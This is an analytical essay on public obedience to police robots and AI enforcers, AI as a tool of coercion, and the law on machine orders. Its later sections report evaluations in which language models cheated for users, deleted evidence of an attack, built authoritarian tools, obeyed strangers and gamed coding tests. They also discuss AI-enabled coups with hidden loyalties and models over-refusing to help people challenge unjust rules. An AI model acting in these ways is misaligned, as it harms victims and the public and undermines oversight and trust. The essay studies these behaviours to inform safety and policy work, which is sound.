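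Politeness is easy to program, and Marcu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Would I Feel More Secure With a Robot?*, cite an experiment in which people found polite guard robots fairer and less intimidating. In Tyler's theory, respect also matters because the police represent a community, so an officer who treats a person with respect shows her that she belongs to it. Bradford, Kyprianides and colleagues (2025), in *To whom am I speaking?*, suggest that people may not draw the same conclusion from a machine's politeness, because they doubt that it can recognise anyone's worth.

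Machines should be good at neutrality, since they can apply the same rule every time, unaffected by mood. Showing good motives is harder, because people can only judge the motives of whoever deployed the machine. That may be enough when they trust those people, as some participants in the staged fire trusted the robot's programmers. But if someone already distrusts the police, a robot probably won't do much to change her mind, though meeting a decent officer might.

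### Police decisions

British police increasingly deal with the public through screens. Bradford and colleagues note that 23% of people in a 1988 survey had approached an officer on the street in the previous 14 months, compared with 1% over a year in a 2020 survey. The two surveys asked about contact differently, but that can hardly explain such a large drop. AI chatbots already handle some online contact, according to the Scottish Institute for Policing Research's *INTERACT Briefing 2 public views on live chat* (2024).

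To find out how people judge such a chatbot, Bradford's team asked 640 people in the UK to read an online chat in which a woman reports graffiti or a burglary to the police. The operator was either a human called Robin or a chatbot called Bobbybot, and both wrote the same words. At the end, the operator either promised to send an officer or just recorded the report.

Participants rated Robin's treatment of Jane as fairer by 0.32 standard deviations, so the average rating for Robin was higher than about 63% of the ratings for Bobbybot. They also thought Robin explained things more clearly and was more likely to base decisions on facts. The researchers had expected Bobbybot to rate higher on this last point, and they suspect that people's general preference for a human influenced this answer too.

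The true gap may be smaller. The team excluded 65 of the 320 people in the human group because those people thought Robin was a machine, but had no reason to exclude anyone from the other group. If those 65 had found the chat cold or mechanical, removing them would have raised Robin's average.

People rated the outcome as less fair when the police only recorded the crime, and the drop was about the same whether the operator was a chatbot or a human. The margin of error on that comparison is about 0.3 standard deviations either way, roughly as large as Robin's lead, so a bad outcome could still lower fairness ratings noticeably more for the chatbot than for the human, or noticeably less. In the Minecraft experiment, workers minded a low rating less when it came from an AI, but they had received the rating themselves, whereas Bradford's participants were judging on Jane's behalf.

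Hobson and colleagues found that the type of decision mattered a great deal. They asked 642 people in the UK to read about an officer who relied either on experience or on an algorithm. In one story, a sergeant decided to search some suspicious-looking men, and in the other, an inspector sent extra patrols to a crime hotspot. The action either succeeded or failed.

People trusted the decision about patrols much less when it came from an algorithm, by about three quarters of a standard deviation. For the search, they trusted the decision equally either way. The paper's abstract says people saw algorithmic decisions as less fair, but the overall difference was not statistically significant, and it appeared only for the patrols. Failure reduced trust by about the same amount whether or not the officer had used an algorithm.

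In all of these stories, a human officer carried out the decision. The experiment therefore measured how people see officers who follow an algorithm, which may differ from how they would see a robot that stopped them itself.

### Reasons and human review

Giving people specific reasons for a decision narrows the gap considerably. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany letters with official decisions about an asylum seeker's request to move, a daycare place and a university application. Each letter either had an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated.

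The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. The daycare letter, for example, turned a mother down. Some versions gave no reason, and others either said only that the authority had followed the "applicable regulations" or stated only the general rule. The most specific versions added either the cause (the centres she had chosen were full) or what would have changed the result (choosing centres farther away).

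The table compares each version with a human decision given without reasons. The figures are points on a seven-point fairness scale, calculated from the researchers' statistical model, which adjusts for age, gender, education and parenthood.

| Reasons in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.58 |
| "Applicable regulations" | +0.40 | −0.28 |
| General rule | +0.34 | −0.10 |
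| Cause in this case | +0.82 | +0.64 |
| What would have changed the result | +0.74 | +0.53 |

People rated an automated decision with a specific reason as fairer than a human decision without one. A traffic robot could easily give such reasons, for example "your front wheel is over the line", although nobody in this experiment was being told off. The phrase "applicable regulations" also raised the ratings, which is less reassuring because it gave the mother no information about her case.

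Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia's results also suggest that people would accept a machine more if they thought it did its job well. Their analysis linked the human judge's advantage mainly to beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness, and less to whether the judge understood people or gave them a voice. If that is right, an AI judge with a better record than human judges could eventually seem just as fair. But the analysis was exploratory, and people who already think a procedure is fair may assume it is also accurate. Human judges were not rated very highly either, averaging 4.4 out of 7 for fairness according to Innovation Origins, which puts the number of participants at 6,000.

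Many people like a combination of human and machine best. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's *Fair governance with humans and machines* (2023), 1,598 Americans rated ways of making decisions about police patrols, school admissions and where to settle refugees. On a seven-point scale, they gave 4.64 to an algorithm deciding alone and 4.89 to a human deciding alone. A human who used an algorithm but always made a separate assessment scored 5.20. When the human usually relied on the algorithm, the score was 4.84, close to the score for a human alone.

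Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, confirmed this in two experiments in which 7,651 people judged decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. The fairness gap disappeared when a human reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, even if the review was minimal. They warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed automated process seem legitimate. A police force could do this unintentionally. If an officer approved hundreds of a robot's fines an hour with a click, people might consider them as fair as fines she had written herself.

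### Attitudes to police robots

There is less evidence about physical police robots. Marcu and colleagues interviewed 17 people in the United States in 2020 and showed them photographs of a Knightscope K5 security robot edited into an airport, a shopping mall, a grocery store, a playground and a residential street. Participants were willing to accept some surveillance to prevent crime in places they considered riskier. They objected to facial recognition because it could identify people who had committed no crime.

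Some of the women interviewed saw advantages in having such robots around, but there was also concern about their use in marginalised communities. None of the 17 participants was Black, so the study doesn't show how Black Americans, who have particular reason to worry about biased policing, see these robots. Participants were also unsure how much the robot decided for itself. This makes legitimacy hard to judge, because people can't tell whose motives to consider if they don't know whether a program or a distant operator is in charge.

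Police officers may welcome robots. *Attitudes Toward AI-powered Robots in Policing* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,194 officers in a northern Chinese city in May 2025. The officers watched two 30-second simulations. In one, a friendly humanoid service robot comforted a lost girl. In the other, a crime-fighting robot met a suspicious person in a dark alley, used facial recognition and investigated. On a scale from 7 to 42, support averaged 31.45 for the service robot and 32.01 for the crime-fighting robot.

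The officers slightly preferred the crime-fighting robot. Their support score is the sum of seven answers, each scored from 1 to 6, so the difference is 0.08 points per question. If everyone saw the service robot first, the order of the videos could explain the difference. Officers who supported one robot usually supported the other, and those more confident in their own authority supported both more strongly.

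The high level of support is more striking than the preference, but it may partly reflect how the researchers recruited participants. They sent the survey to internal police chat groups with help from a police college, and they don't know how many officers ignored it. They also link the support to the Chinese government's promotion of surveillance technology. The officers would work alongside the robots, so their approval doesn't show whether the people taking orders would see the robots as legitimate.

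### Why acceptance and obedience come apart

Legitimacy is only one of the things that affect whether people obey. An e-bike rider in Hangzhou may think a traffic robot has no right to give her orders and still obey it to avoid being reported. Another rider may strongly support traffic robots in a poll but ignore one because he is late for work. Similarly, some participants in the file-renaming study called the robot legitimate but quit anyway.

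Answering a survey also differs from being stopped by a robot on the street. A person who approves of police robots may be picturing them stopping other people, such as cyclists on her pavement. When a robot stops her, she has to decide within seconds how to respond, and she may hardly think about her general opinion of the policy.

If Tyler is right, riders who accept the robot's authority will probably stay behind the line even at junctions with no robot, where they face no penalty, while riders who obey only to avoid a fine probably won't. A city could therefore get nearly perfect obedience where it has robots and still lose respect for its traffic rules elsewhere. Henning and Langenbach similarly warn that people may stop complying and cooperating with an automated government if they think its procedures are unfair, even when its decisions are more accurate.

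People may also resent the machine. *Comply or resist?*, by Zhang and Bove, is a plan, with no results, to interview people in China who had dealt with robots that enforced pandemic rules. In several eastern cities, robot dogs patrolled the streets and told residents to get tested or vaccinated, and at major airports other robots checked travellers' temperatures and health codes. Zhang and Bove expect people to accept robots less than human officers, as Norwegian fishers accepted monitoring by drones less than inspections by coastguards. They also predict that people who consider a rule unfair will feel reactance and misbehave towards the robot.

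Such a person might take the test because the authorities require it, then kick the robot on the way home. Whether a study recorded this as obedience or defiance would depend on whether it counted tests or damaged robots. The survey of Chinese officers by Chen and colleagues lists such vandalism among the reasons New York retired its subway robot.

### Could machines be more legitimate than biased police?

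Supporters of machine enforcement can point out that the officers it would replace are often biased. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe an experiment by Miller and Keiser in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested the local force had too few Black officers. Hobson's team offers a similar explanation for why people trusted an algorithm as much as a sergeant to decide on a search. The public may be more willing to let a machine decide because British police have a well-documented record of bias in stop and search.

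Critics reply that an algorithm can learn the same bias from police records. Suppose two districts each have 100 offences a month and each patrol detects ten of them. If the police start with two patrols in the first district and one in the second, they will record 20 offences in the first and ten in the second. An algorithm that assigns patrols in proportion to recorded crime will keep that split, and each month's records will appear to justify it, although both districts have the same amount of crime. Hobson and colleagues quote a critic of predictive policing who says that it puts a "neutral technology veneer" on discrimination.

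This objection has less force against a camera that photographs every car that runs a red light, because the camera doesn't rely on old records. But somebody still decides where to put the camera. If a city installed its robots only in poor districts, they could treat every rider there identically and still fine the poor far more often than the rich.

People don't always see accurate enforcement as fair. Bradford and colleagues cite two studies in which automated traffic enforcement could seem less fair than enforcement by people, even when the machines' judgement was at least as good. One explanation is that the system treats drivers as suspects without the respect a good officer would show them. This fits Miller and Keiser's result if people compare the machine with the officer they expect to meet, because replacing the officer with a camera is then a loss for drivers who expect courtesy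 but may be a relief for those who expect harassment.

People who face discrimination do not necessarily want machines in charge. In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, adding human review made an algorithm's decisions seem as fair as a human judge's to White and conservative participants. Review only narrowed the gap for Black liberals, who still considered a human judge fairer than a human with an algorithm. They may have doubted that a brief review would catch an algorithm's bias.

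The case for seeing machines as more legitimate than biased officers is therefore strongest when they enforce narrow rules that a sensor can check, such as stopping at a red light, in rich and poor districts alike. It is much weaker when they predict who or where the police should watch. AI can also be used to monitor the police, for example by reviewing cases for signs of misconduct. *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government* (Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) included this use alongside predictive policing in a survey experiment with 4,200 people. For someone whose main complaint is biased officers, such reviews may be a more direct remedy than a robot on her street.

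## What do the results imply for AI used to coerce people?

Machines could make coercion easier, mainly because they may carry out orders that police officers and soldiers would refuse. In most experiments people obey machines somewhat less than they obey humans, but a government with enough cheap machines could make up the difference.

Coercion can fail because the people being threatened refuse to comply, or because the people sent to threaten them refuse orders. Nearly all the experiments with robot experimenters, guards and rescuers test whether the public obeys the machine. Other studies test whether the machine obeys its owner, by giving language models orders that many people would refuse.

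### How much the public's reluctance is worth

SWPS University reports that 63% of people in the Polish file-renaming study obeyed a robot and 75% obeyed a human. If these rates held for police orders, human officers who approached 100 people would get 75 to comply. Robots would have to approach about 119 people (75 / 0.63) to get the same number, so a police force would need about 19% more robots than officers.

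This assumes that a robot approaches as many people as an officer does, and that people in the street respond to orders the way volunteers in a Polish laboratory responded to requests to keep renaming files. Neither assumption is likely to be quite right. A robot that can work all night may approach more people than an officer. The volunteers faced no penalty, and nobody told them to do anything they strongly objected to.

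Still, the gap in obedience is weak protection. On these assumptions, robots are cheaper if each costs less than 84% as much as an officer. With the Canadian rates of 46% and 86%, the force would need 87% more robots than officers, and the break-even cost would fall to 53% of an officer's. Robots need no salary or pension, so they could plausibly cost less than either threshold.

The robot would do worse than a human if the goal were to get work out of people. The Polish participants renamed over a third fewer files under the robot, so an employer would need about 58% more sessions with the robot to get the same number renamed.

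Extra robots are also less useful when nearly everybody has to comply. The 119 robot encounters produce 44 refusals, compared with 25 from 100 with human officers. A traffic department could accept that, but police trying to clear a square may not. They could send a second robot to everyone who ignored the first. If it had the same 63% chance of success with each of them, 86% of the crowd would leave. But people who ignored the first robot are probably more likely than others to ignore the second, so the true figure would be lower.

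### Dice, taxes and dishonest instructions

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) compared how people and language models respond to requests to cheat. The researchers had 390 people write instructions for someone else to report ten die rolls on their behalf. Higher numbers earned the writer more, from 1 to 6 cents per reported roll, so an instruction to report a six every time was a request to cheat as much as possible. The researchers gave the instructions to OpenAI's GPT-4 and to 975 other people, who could earn a bonus by doing what the writer wanted.

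Both GPT-4 and the human agents almost always followed honest instructions. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* reports that, when told to cheat fully, GPT-4 complied 93% of the time and the human agents 42%. In another task, the people who wrote the instructions earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare it for a 35% tax, which went to the Red Cross. GPT-4 carried out 61% of the requests to declare nothing, and the human agents carried out 26%.

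Most of the human agents gave up a bonus rather than cheat fully for somebody else. We can't infer from this how many soldiers would refuse an order. A soldier may go to prison for refusing, which makes refusal much harder, but an order to shoot at a crowd also gives her a far stronger reason to refuse than a request to misreport a die roll does.

Other models behaved much like GPT-4. In the die task, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. When Köbis and colleagues added warnings, an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls had more effect than a general reminder about fairness and integrity. The ban worked best at the end of the user's instructions. It offers little protection against an owner who means to misuse a machine and controls the whole system, because that owner can leave the ban out.

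### What newer models do

All four of those models date from 2023 or 2024. Later models vary much more, and their behaviour depends heavily on how obvious the harm is.

Rivasseau (2026) gave 16 models a criminal order in *I must delete the evidence*. Each model was told to monitor employees' messages at a fictional bank, obey the chief executive, and protect profits. In the messages, an employee found evidence of fraud, went to meet the chief executive in the basement, and then wrote to a colleague that he was trapped and bleeding. The chief executive told the model that the employee had been dealt with "permanently" and asked it to delete everything the employee had sent that day.

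Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times with each of the 16 models. Twelve models deleted messages in at least half of their runs, and seven did so in every run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 never deleted any, and GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in all ten runs. A model that refused all ten times could still have a compliance rate of up to about 31%, and it might respond differently to a differently worded order.

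Claude 3.5 Sonnet cheated almost every time in the die task, but it refused all ten requests to cover up an attack. The die task is therefore a poor guide to how a model would respond to a violent order. Models apparently comply less when the harm looks more serious, which also fits the finding that they cheated less in the tax task, where the victim was a charity.

An owner can exploit this by making the harm harder to see. *The Dictatorship Eval*, by the political scientist Andy Hall, describes a March 2026 test of five models on 138 scenarios drawn from the methods of past authoritarian governments. When Hall asked directly, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every request. GPT-5.4, for example, refused to build a system that would disrupt protests and identify their organisers by facial recognition. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most requests, Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with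 nearly 80%.

Hall then presented the requests as routine programming jobs, in code with an openly authoritarian purpose. All five models did nearly everything he asked. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database, and Claude Opus 4.6 added logging to a system that gave worse answers to people it had identified as the company's critics. Claude refused to improve code for finding and targeting dissidents, but such refusals were very rare. Other AI models scored the answers, and Hall had not yet checked a sample of the scores against human ratings, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the contrast between the two kinds of request.

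Human bureaucracies divide work in the same way. A clerk who updates a list of addresses may not know that the police will use it to make arrests. But the clerk can find out by hearing rumours, recognising a neighbour's name or reading about the arrests afterwards, while a model that is given one file at a time may have no way to find out.

These results go out of date quickly. Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, reports that Anthropic now uses his scenarios to train and test its Claude models, and that Claude Opus 4.8 did better on them. A higher score after such training doesn't prove that the model would recognise a new kind of request, and Free Systems gives this as a reason to keep future scenarios secret. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found an even faster change in a related behaviour, cheating on coding tests without being told to. Claude versions released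 between September 2025 and June 2026 cheated in 52% to 80% of runs, while those released from July onwards cheated in 0% to 1.7%.

If a developer can reduce bad behaviour this quickly, a government with its own model can probably train it to refuse less. It may not need to, because it can choose a model that already obeys. In a later run of Hall's test on 20 models, Claude Fable 5 refused 91% of the requests and Llama 4 Maverick refused none, according to *The Alignment Tax*, a post on the blog Live in the Future. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, found a similar split when models were asked to persuade people towards clearly harmful ends. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried, and Gemini 3 Pro almost always did.

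People who want dishonest work done seem to look for a willing agent. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent based on its past die-roll reports. People preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. The average refusal rate across models may therefore matter less than the refusal rate of the most obedient model that can do the job.

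A machine that obeys its owner may also obey other people. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), AI agents (systems that can act on a computer as well as write) complied with most requests from people who did not own them, and disclosed 124 email records. They mainly refused requests that were obviously suspicious. The same weakness that lets a ruler misuse such agents could also let his opponents take them over.

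Burton (2026) reports in *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* that lower-status AI agents were more likely to follow harmful requests in simulated conversations. An owner might therefore make agents more obedient by telling each one that it is a junior member of staff.

### Rulers and the people they depend on

No ruler can personally arrest or shoot many people. A political order to use force passes through commanders, officers and clerks, and any of them may refuse it, delay it or warn the intended victims.

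Such refusals have sometimes decided the outcome. In February 1986, Philippine helicopter crews sent against a rebel camp in Manila landed there and joined the rebels, and President Ferdinand Marcos fled the country a day later. In August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed.

In other cases, refusal failed. When the Chinese government imposed martial law in May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing. The government could replace him, so the army went in under other commanders and killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more. A military court sentenced Xu to five years in prison.

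These cases show that refusal can stop a ruler, but not how often it does. Historians remember the units that changed sides better than the many that followed orders. Officers may also refuse because they expect the ruler to lose, not only because they think the order is wrong. Most of Milgram's participants obeyed to the end even though nobody could punish them for stopping, so a ruler's opponents would be unwise to rely on most of his forces refusing.

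Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in a 2025 report, *AI-Enabled Coups*, that a small group could seize power without many people's cooperation if AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials. The systems might openly answer to one leader, or somebody might build them with a loyalty hidden even from the institution using them. Davidson discusses the report in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

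The argument depends on three conditions. Machines have to be able to do the work, including physical work in places where people are trying to stop them. They have to follow orders, and the ruler has to control them without depending on other people who could refuse. None of the obedience experiments tests the first condition. On the second, the results from Köbis, Rivasseau and Hall suggest that at least some capable models would obey many harmful orders. On the third, somebody has to train, repair and update the machines, so a ruler might come to depend on a few dozen engineers instead of thousands of soldiers. The engineers would be easier to watch and reward than an army, but each of them could do more damage than a single soldier could.

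AI could also make human forces more obedient. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, summarises an argument he and the security expert Bruce Schneier made in *Foreign Affairs*. Dictators need subordinates, but subordinates may shirk, steal, leak or conspire, and the most capable are also the most dangerous. Rulers therefore often choose loyal people over competent ones, and govern badly as a result. A ruler can use AI to replace subordinates or to watch them more closely, for example by flagging a change in an official's spending or meetings.

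Using AI to monitor officers may matter sooner than replacing them with robots, because it doesn't require robots that can fight. Officers who are thinking of refusing orders usually need to know that others will join them. If software detects them as soon as they start talking to each other, each has to decide alone, and a ruler can remove them one at a time.

Robots' decisions would also be less independent than soldiers'. If each of 1,000 soldiers independently has a 10% chance of refusing an order, about 100 will refuse and the other 900 may still carry it out. A thousand robots that run the same model will mostly obey or refuse together. A well-trained model could therefore stop an illegal order more completely than any group of officers could, but if the model were badly trained, no robot would object.

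Anthropic wants its models to refuse in this way. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, says that illegitimate seizures of power have needed "many hands" and asks Claude to think of itself as one of them. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and says Claude should refuse to help with such a seizure even if Anthropic asks.

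The document's absolute ban covers only attempts to gain extreme and illegitimate control over society. In most other cases, Claude has to judge whether a use of power is legitimate by considering whether the process is fair, whether courts or elections can check the power, and whether it is used openly. An order to disperse an ordinary demonstration would usually be one of these cases. Claude would often have to decide with little information, since the document says it typically can't verify who is giving it instructions. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) notes that the document never uses the term "human rights", although the 2023 version referred to the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

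Hall sets out the case against having models make these judgements. The same request for "citizen engagement scoring" could come from a normal city government or a repressive one, and a model that refused everything open to misuse would be useless for legitimate public work. Such a model would also let private companies decide which requests an elected government may make. This objection is strongest where courts and elections work, because someone other than the model can then stop an abuse, and much weaker where a ruler has already taken control of the courts.

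A model that refuses improper orders may also refuse to help the public resist improper rules. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, 2026) tested whether models would help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by someone with no right to impose them. The models refused 75.4% of the time, often after discussing what was wrong with the rule. A machine enforcer built on such a model might refuse to compile a list of dissidents for its owner but still insist that a citizen obey an absurd curfew.

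### From the experiments to the street

The experiments suggest several ways in which machines could help someone coerce people. All of them require a step that nobody has tested.

A police force lends its authority to any robot it sends out. The online study by Weerawardhana and colleagues supports this, since more people said they would hand over their identity document if a security guard had deployed the robot. But the increase was small, and participants only imagined the encounter. Researchers would need to test whether people obey an order they dislike when real officers visibly support the robot. If compliance were much higher with the officers present than without them, most of the authority would belong to the officers.

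People who trust a robot's directions may follow it somewhere that harms them. In the staged fire, people followed the robot even when they had just seen it get lost. Police who wanted to trap a crowd could have a robot announce a safe way out that actually led to a cordon. But the participants had no reason to think the robot's owner wanted to harm them, and most of the few it directed to a dark, blocked room did not go. Demonstrators who already distrust the police would probably ignore the announcement, but bystanders who only wanted to get home would be easier to mislead.

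Constant monitoring can work even if people don't trust the AI. A rider in Hangzhou may obey a traffic robot because she expects a fine. Laboratory results on monitoring are mixed. People monitored by an AI complained more and produced fewer ideas than people monitored by a person, and students who didn't know the rules lied more boldly to a machine auditor than to a human one. But those students couldn't lose money, and hidden rules might have the opposite effect on someone who could lose a job or go to prison. Nobody has tested this over months with penalties that people fear.

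Someone with no authority could put police markings on a robot. The best evidence that this might work comes from the Harvard dormitories, where most people let the robot in once researchers disguised it as a delivery robot. But they were doing the robot a favour, and people may be more suspicious of a robot that demands money or orders them into a van. A field test with a fake police robot would be hard to justify ethically and illegal in many places.

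People can also deceive an AI system by impersonating its owner. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* obeyed even strangers who didn't pretend to own them. A fleet of enforcement robots with that weakness could take orders from a criminal or a foreign government, and the people they stopped would have no way of knowing.

Finally, machines put distance between the person who gives an order and the person harmed by it. Milgram found that fewer people went to 450 volts when the learner was in the same room, and Rahwan told the Max Planck Society that AI creates a "convenient moral distance" between people and their actions. In Köbis's experiments, about 95% of participants were honest when they reported their own die rolls, about 75% when they had to give a machine an exact rule for each roll, and about 15% when they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

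The dial resembles how a senior official might use an AI system. She could set a target, such as clearing a square by six o'clock, and leave the methods to the system. If it used violence, she could tell herself she had never asked for it. She could give a human commander a similar target, but he might ask what she meant or demand the order in writing.

The distance created by giving vague instructions differs somewhat from the distance created by delegating to a machine. When people wrote instructions in ordinary language for the die task, the researchers found no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. The difference in the tax task was small: people intended machines to declare 83% of their income and humans 85%. The experiments therefore support a warning about vague goals more strongly than a claim that people give crueller orders to machines. The experiments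 also had no identifiable victim, and an official willing to cheat a research budget of a few cents might still hesitate to have a particular person beaten.

### Why the experiments may say little about coercion

Threats work even when people don't recognize the authority of whoever makes them, as when a mugger with a knife demands a wallet. If a robot can injure people, lock a gate or freeze a bank account, they may obey it even if they have little respect for it, and the obedience rates from file-renaming tasks would greatly understate its power. Researchers have mostly left threats out of their experiments for good ethical reasons.

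Whether people feel that a robot has authority still affects how many of them the police have to coerce. If 63 people in 100 leave when a robot tells them to, the police have to use force or penalties on the other 37. If only 20 leave, the police have to do so with 80, and may not have enough officers or cells. The experiments can help estimate how many people would go along before anyone carries out a threat, but not how the rest would respond to one.

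The public can also resist by ignoring or attacking the machines. About half of the pedestrians in the Japanese shopping mall ignored the robot that told them to put their phones away. In 2017 an animal charity in San Francisco used a security robot to patrol outside its building, where homeless people had been camping. People threw a tarpaulin over the robot, knocked it over and smeared barbecue sauce on its sensors. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people set fire to several driverless taxis, and Waymo, which ran them, suspended service in the area.

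Sabotage like this is easier when the target is a machine, because nobody has to hurt a person and the sensors are fragile. If vandals kept one robot in five out of service, a police force would need about 149 robots to match 100 officers, up from 119 in the calculation with the Polish rates. However, a robot with cameras can record the people who damage it. A government, unlike the charity in San Francisco, could punish them severely and might soon deter most of them. Nobody has measured how often people attack enforcement robots when the penalties are serious.

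Governments may also overestimate what AI can do. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, L. Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian (2026) argue that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression, although people often imagine it makes repression cheap, fast and precise. One plausible weakness is that frightened people hide what they think, so a system that learns from their behaviour has little reliable information about who opposes the government.

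Machine enforcement could make policing less violent. An officer who thinks a suspect is reaching for a gun may shoot because she is afraid of dying. A robot risks only damage, so it can wait to see what is in his hand, and it doesn't get angry when insulted. A machine that enforces a narrow rule, such as stopping at a red light, can also be less biased than an officer. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people, which could help a victim prove what happened if she or a court can get the records.

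Whether total violence fell would depend on how often the police used the machines. Officers now have to choose whom to stop because their numbers are limited. If robots halved the chance of injury in each stop but made stops so easy that the police carried out three times as many, 50% more people would be injured.

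## Which laws and designs would let people refuse or challenge a machine's order?

In most places a passer-by probably has no legal duty to obey a police robot itself. Laws against disobedience refer to orders from police officers, so a robot's order counts only if an officer is giving it through the robot, and someone facing the robot usually can't tell whether one is. The European Union's new rules on AI mostly don't cover machines that only tell people what to do. Designers could make such machines easier to challenge, but researchers have tested few of the ways to do it.

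### Must a passer-by obey a police robot?

The provisions on officers' directions in Californian, British and Chinese traffic law do not mention orders from a machine. Section 2800 of California's Vehicle Code makes it an offence to wilfully refuse a lawful order, signal or direction from a uniformed peace officer who is enforcing the code. Section 35 of Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence for a driver to ignore a direction to stop from a constable or traffic officer who is regulating traffic. China's Road Traffic Safety Law counts a traffic police officer's commands as a traffic signal, along with lights, signs and road markings.

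Courts have rarely had to apply such wording to robots, so any answer is partly a guess. The easiest case is an officer speaking through the robot's loudspeaker, because a court would probably treat the order as hers. Even then, California's uniform requirement could be an obstacle. It presumably exists so that people can recognise an officer, and people in the street can't see what an officer in a control room is wearing.

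When software chooses the order, it is much harder to say which officer gave it. In England and Wales, the Anti-social Behaviour, Crime and Policing Act 2014 sometimes lets a constable in uniform order a person to leave an area. The constable must have reasonable grounds to suspect that the person's behaviour there has contributed, or is likely to contribute, to harassment, disorder or crime. An officer who told a robot that morning to keep a square clear has formed no suspicion about the people it later orders to leave. Someone who ignored the robot would have a good defence, but might have to make it in court.

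A robot's signals could also be legally binding in Britain without the robot standing in for an officer. British law defines a traffic sign as any object or device, fixed or portable, that conveys requirements to traffic, if regulations specify it or a minister authorises it. A robot with a stop signal could therefore qualify as a kind of portable traffic light. Drivers would have to stop for it, but it would not have an officer's power to demand a cyclist's name.

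Hangzhou's traffic robots time their arm signals to the lights, so a rider who obeys the lights also obeys the robot. Popa (2026), in *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*, reports that Chinese law gives coercive powers to officers rather than equipment, and that a human decides what to do about the violations the robots record. If a robot mistakenly tells a rider who is behind the stop line to move back, and he stays where he is, he has broken no traffic rule. But the record may still show that he ignored three reminders, and the officer who reads it has to notice the robot's mistake.

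Whether someone commits an offence by ignoring an order can also depend on their state of mind. FindLaw discusses a robot, Dot, that ignored police orders to leave the scene of a SWAT operation. A human who did this could face a charge such as failure to obey a lawful order, but a robot has no criminal intent. The need for intent may also protect a woman who walks past a police robot because she thinks it is an advertisement, since she has not wilfully refused an officer. It is less likely to protect her if she recognises the police markings and takes the chance that no officer is controlling the robot. If she is wrong, she may have committed an offence, whereas obeying would take a few minutes. Most people who are unsure will probably obey, so the police have little reason to clear up the uncertainty.

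### Who answers for a wrong order?

Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari (2023), in *Regulating Police Robots*, doubt that people harmed by police robots in the United States will be able to get compensation. Qualified immunity protects officials from being sued unless they violated a "clearly established" right, and in practice courts want an earlier case with nearly identical facts. An earlier ruling had said that police may not release a dog on a suspect who is lying down, but one court held that this did not settle the case of a man who was sitting with his arms raised. Police lawyers could use each new type of robot to argue that a case differs from earlier ones.

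The victim might sue the manufacturer instead. The manufacturer could reply that the police chose how to use the robot, and the police could reply that nobody could have predicted what its software would do. Isaacs and colleagues discuss a proposal from the debate on self-driving cars, under which courts would infer a fault from the circumstances of an accident unless the manufacturer produced evidence against it. They also propose a way to compensate victims without going to court. This would especially suit wrong orders, because most would cause only a detour or a missed train, and few people would hire a lawyer over that.

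Lawmakers could apply the rules for police officers to robots. Isaacs and colleagues think that rules restraining the police should usually carry over, because an arbitrary detention is no less harmful when a robot carries it out. They think that rules giving officers extra powers often should not. American police may pat down some of the people they stop, to protect themselves from hidden weapons, but a robot has no life to protect. For the same reason, shooting at a robot does not give the police grounds to shoot back. Lawmakers might also ban robots from stopping people, or allow it only when a human officer supervises.

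### What the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only if the technique impairs their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to do something they would not otherwise have done, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A police robot that announced a safe way out and led people into a violent trap could well meet these conditions. A robot that openly orders people to leave probably would not, because it deceives nobody about what they are supposed to do. The ban therefore gives people very little help against a machine that relies on its authority.

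The Act's human oversight duties apply to the "high-risk" uses it lists. The policing entries in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* cover systems that assess who may become a victim of crime, work as lie detectors, judge the reliability of evidence, predict offending, or profile people during investigations. The list does not include giving orders to the public. It does include software that monitors and evaluates workers, so a courier with an AI manager may get protections that a pedestrian given orders by a robot does not.

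*Law Enforcement*, a page of examples from the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, says the high-risk policing uses don't include systems that check for speeding, red-light violations or missing motorcycle helmets, or those that detect a fighting stance without identifying anyone. A robot that did what Hangzhou's do would therefore be exempt from most of the Act's duties unless it also used facial recognition to identify riders. Identifying people remotely by their faces is high-risk, and the Act largely bans police from doing it live in public places.

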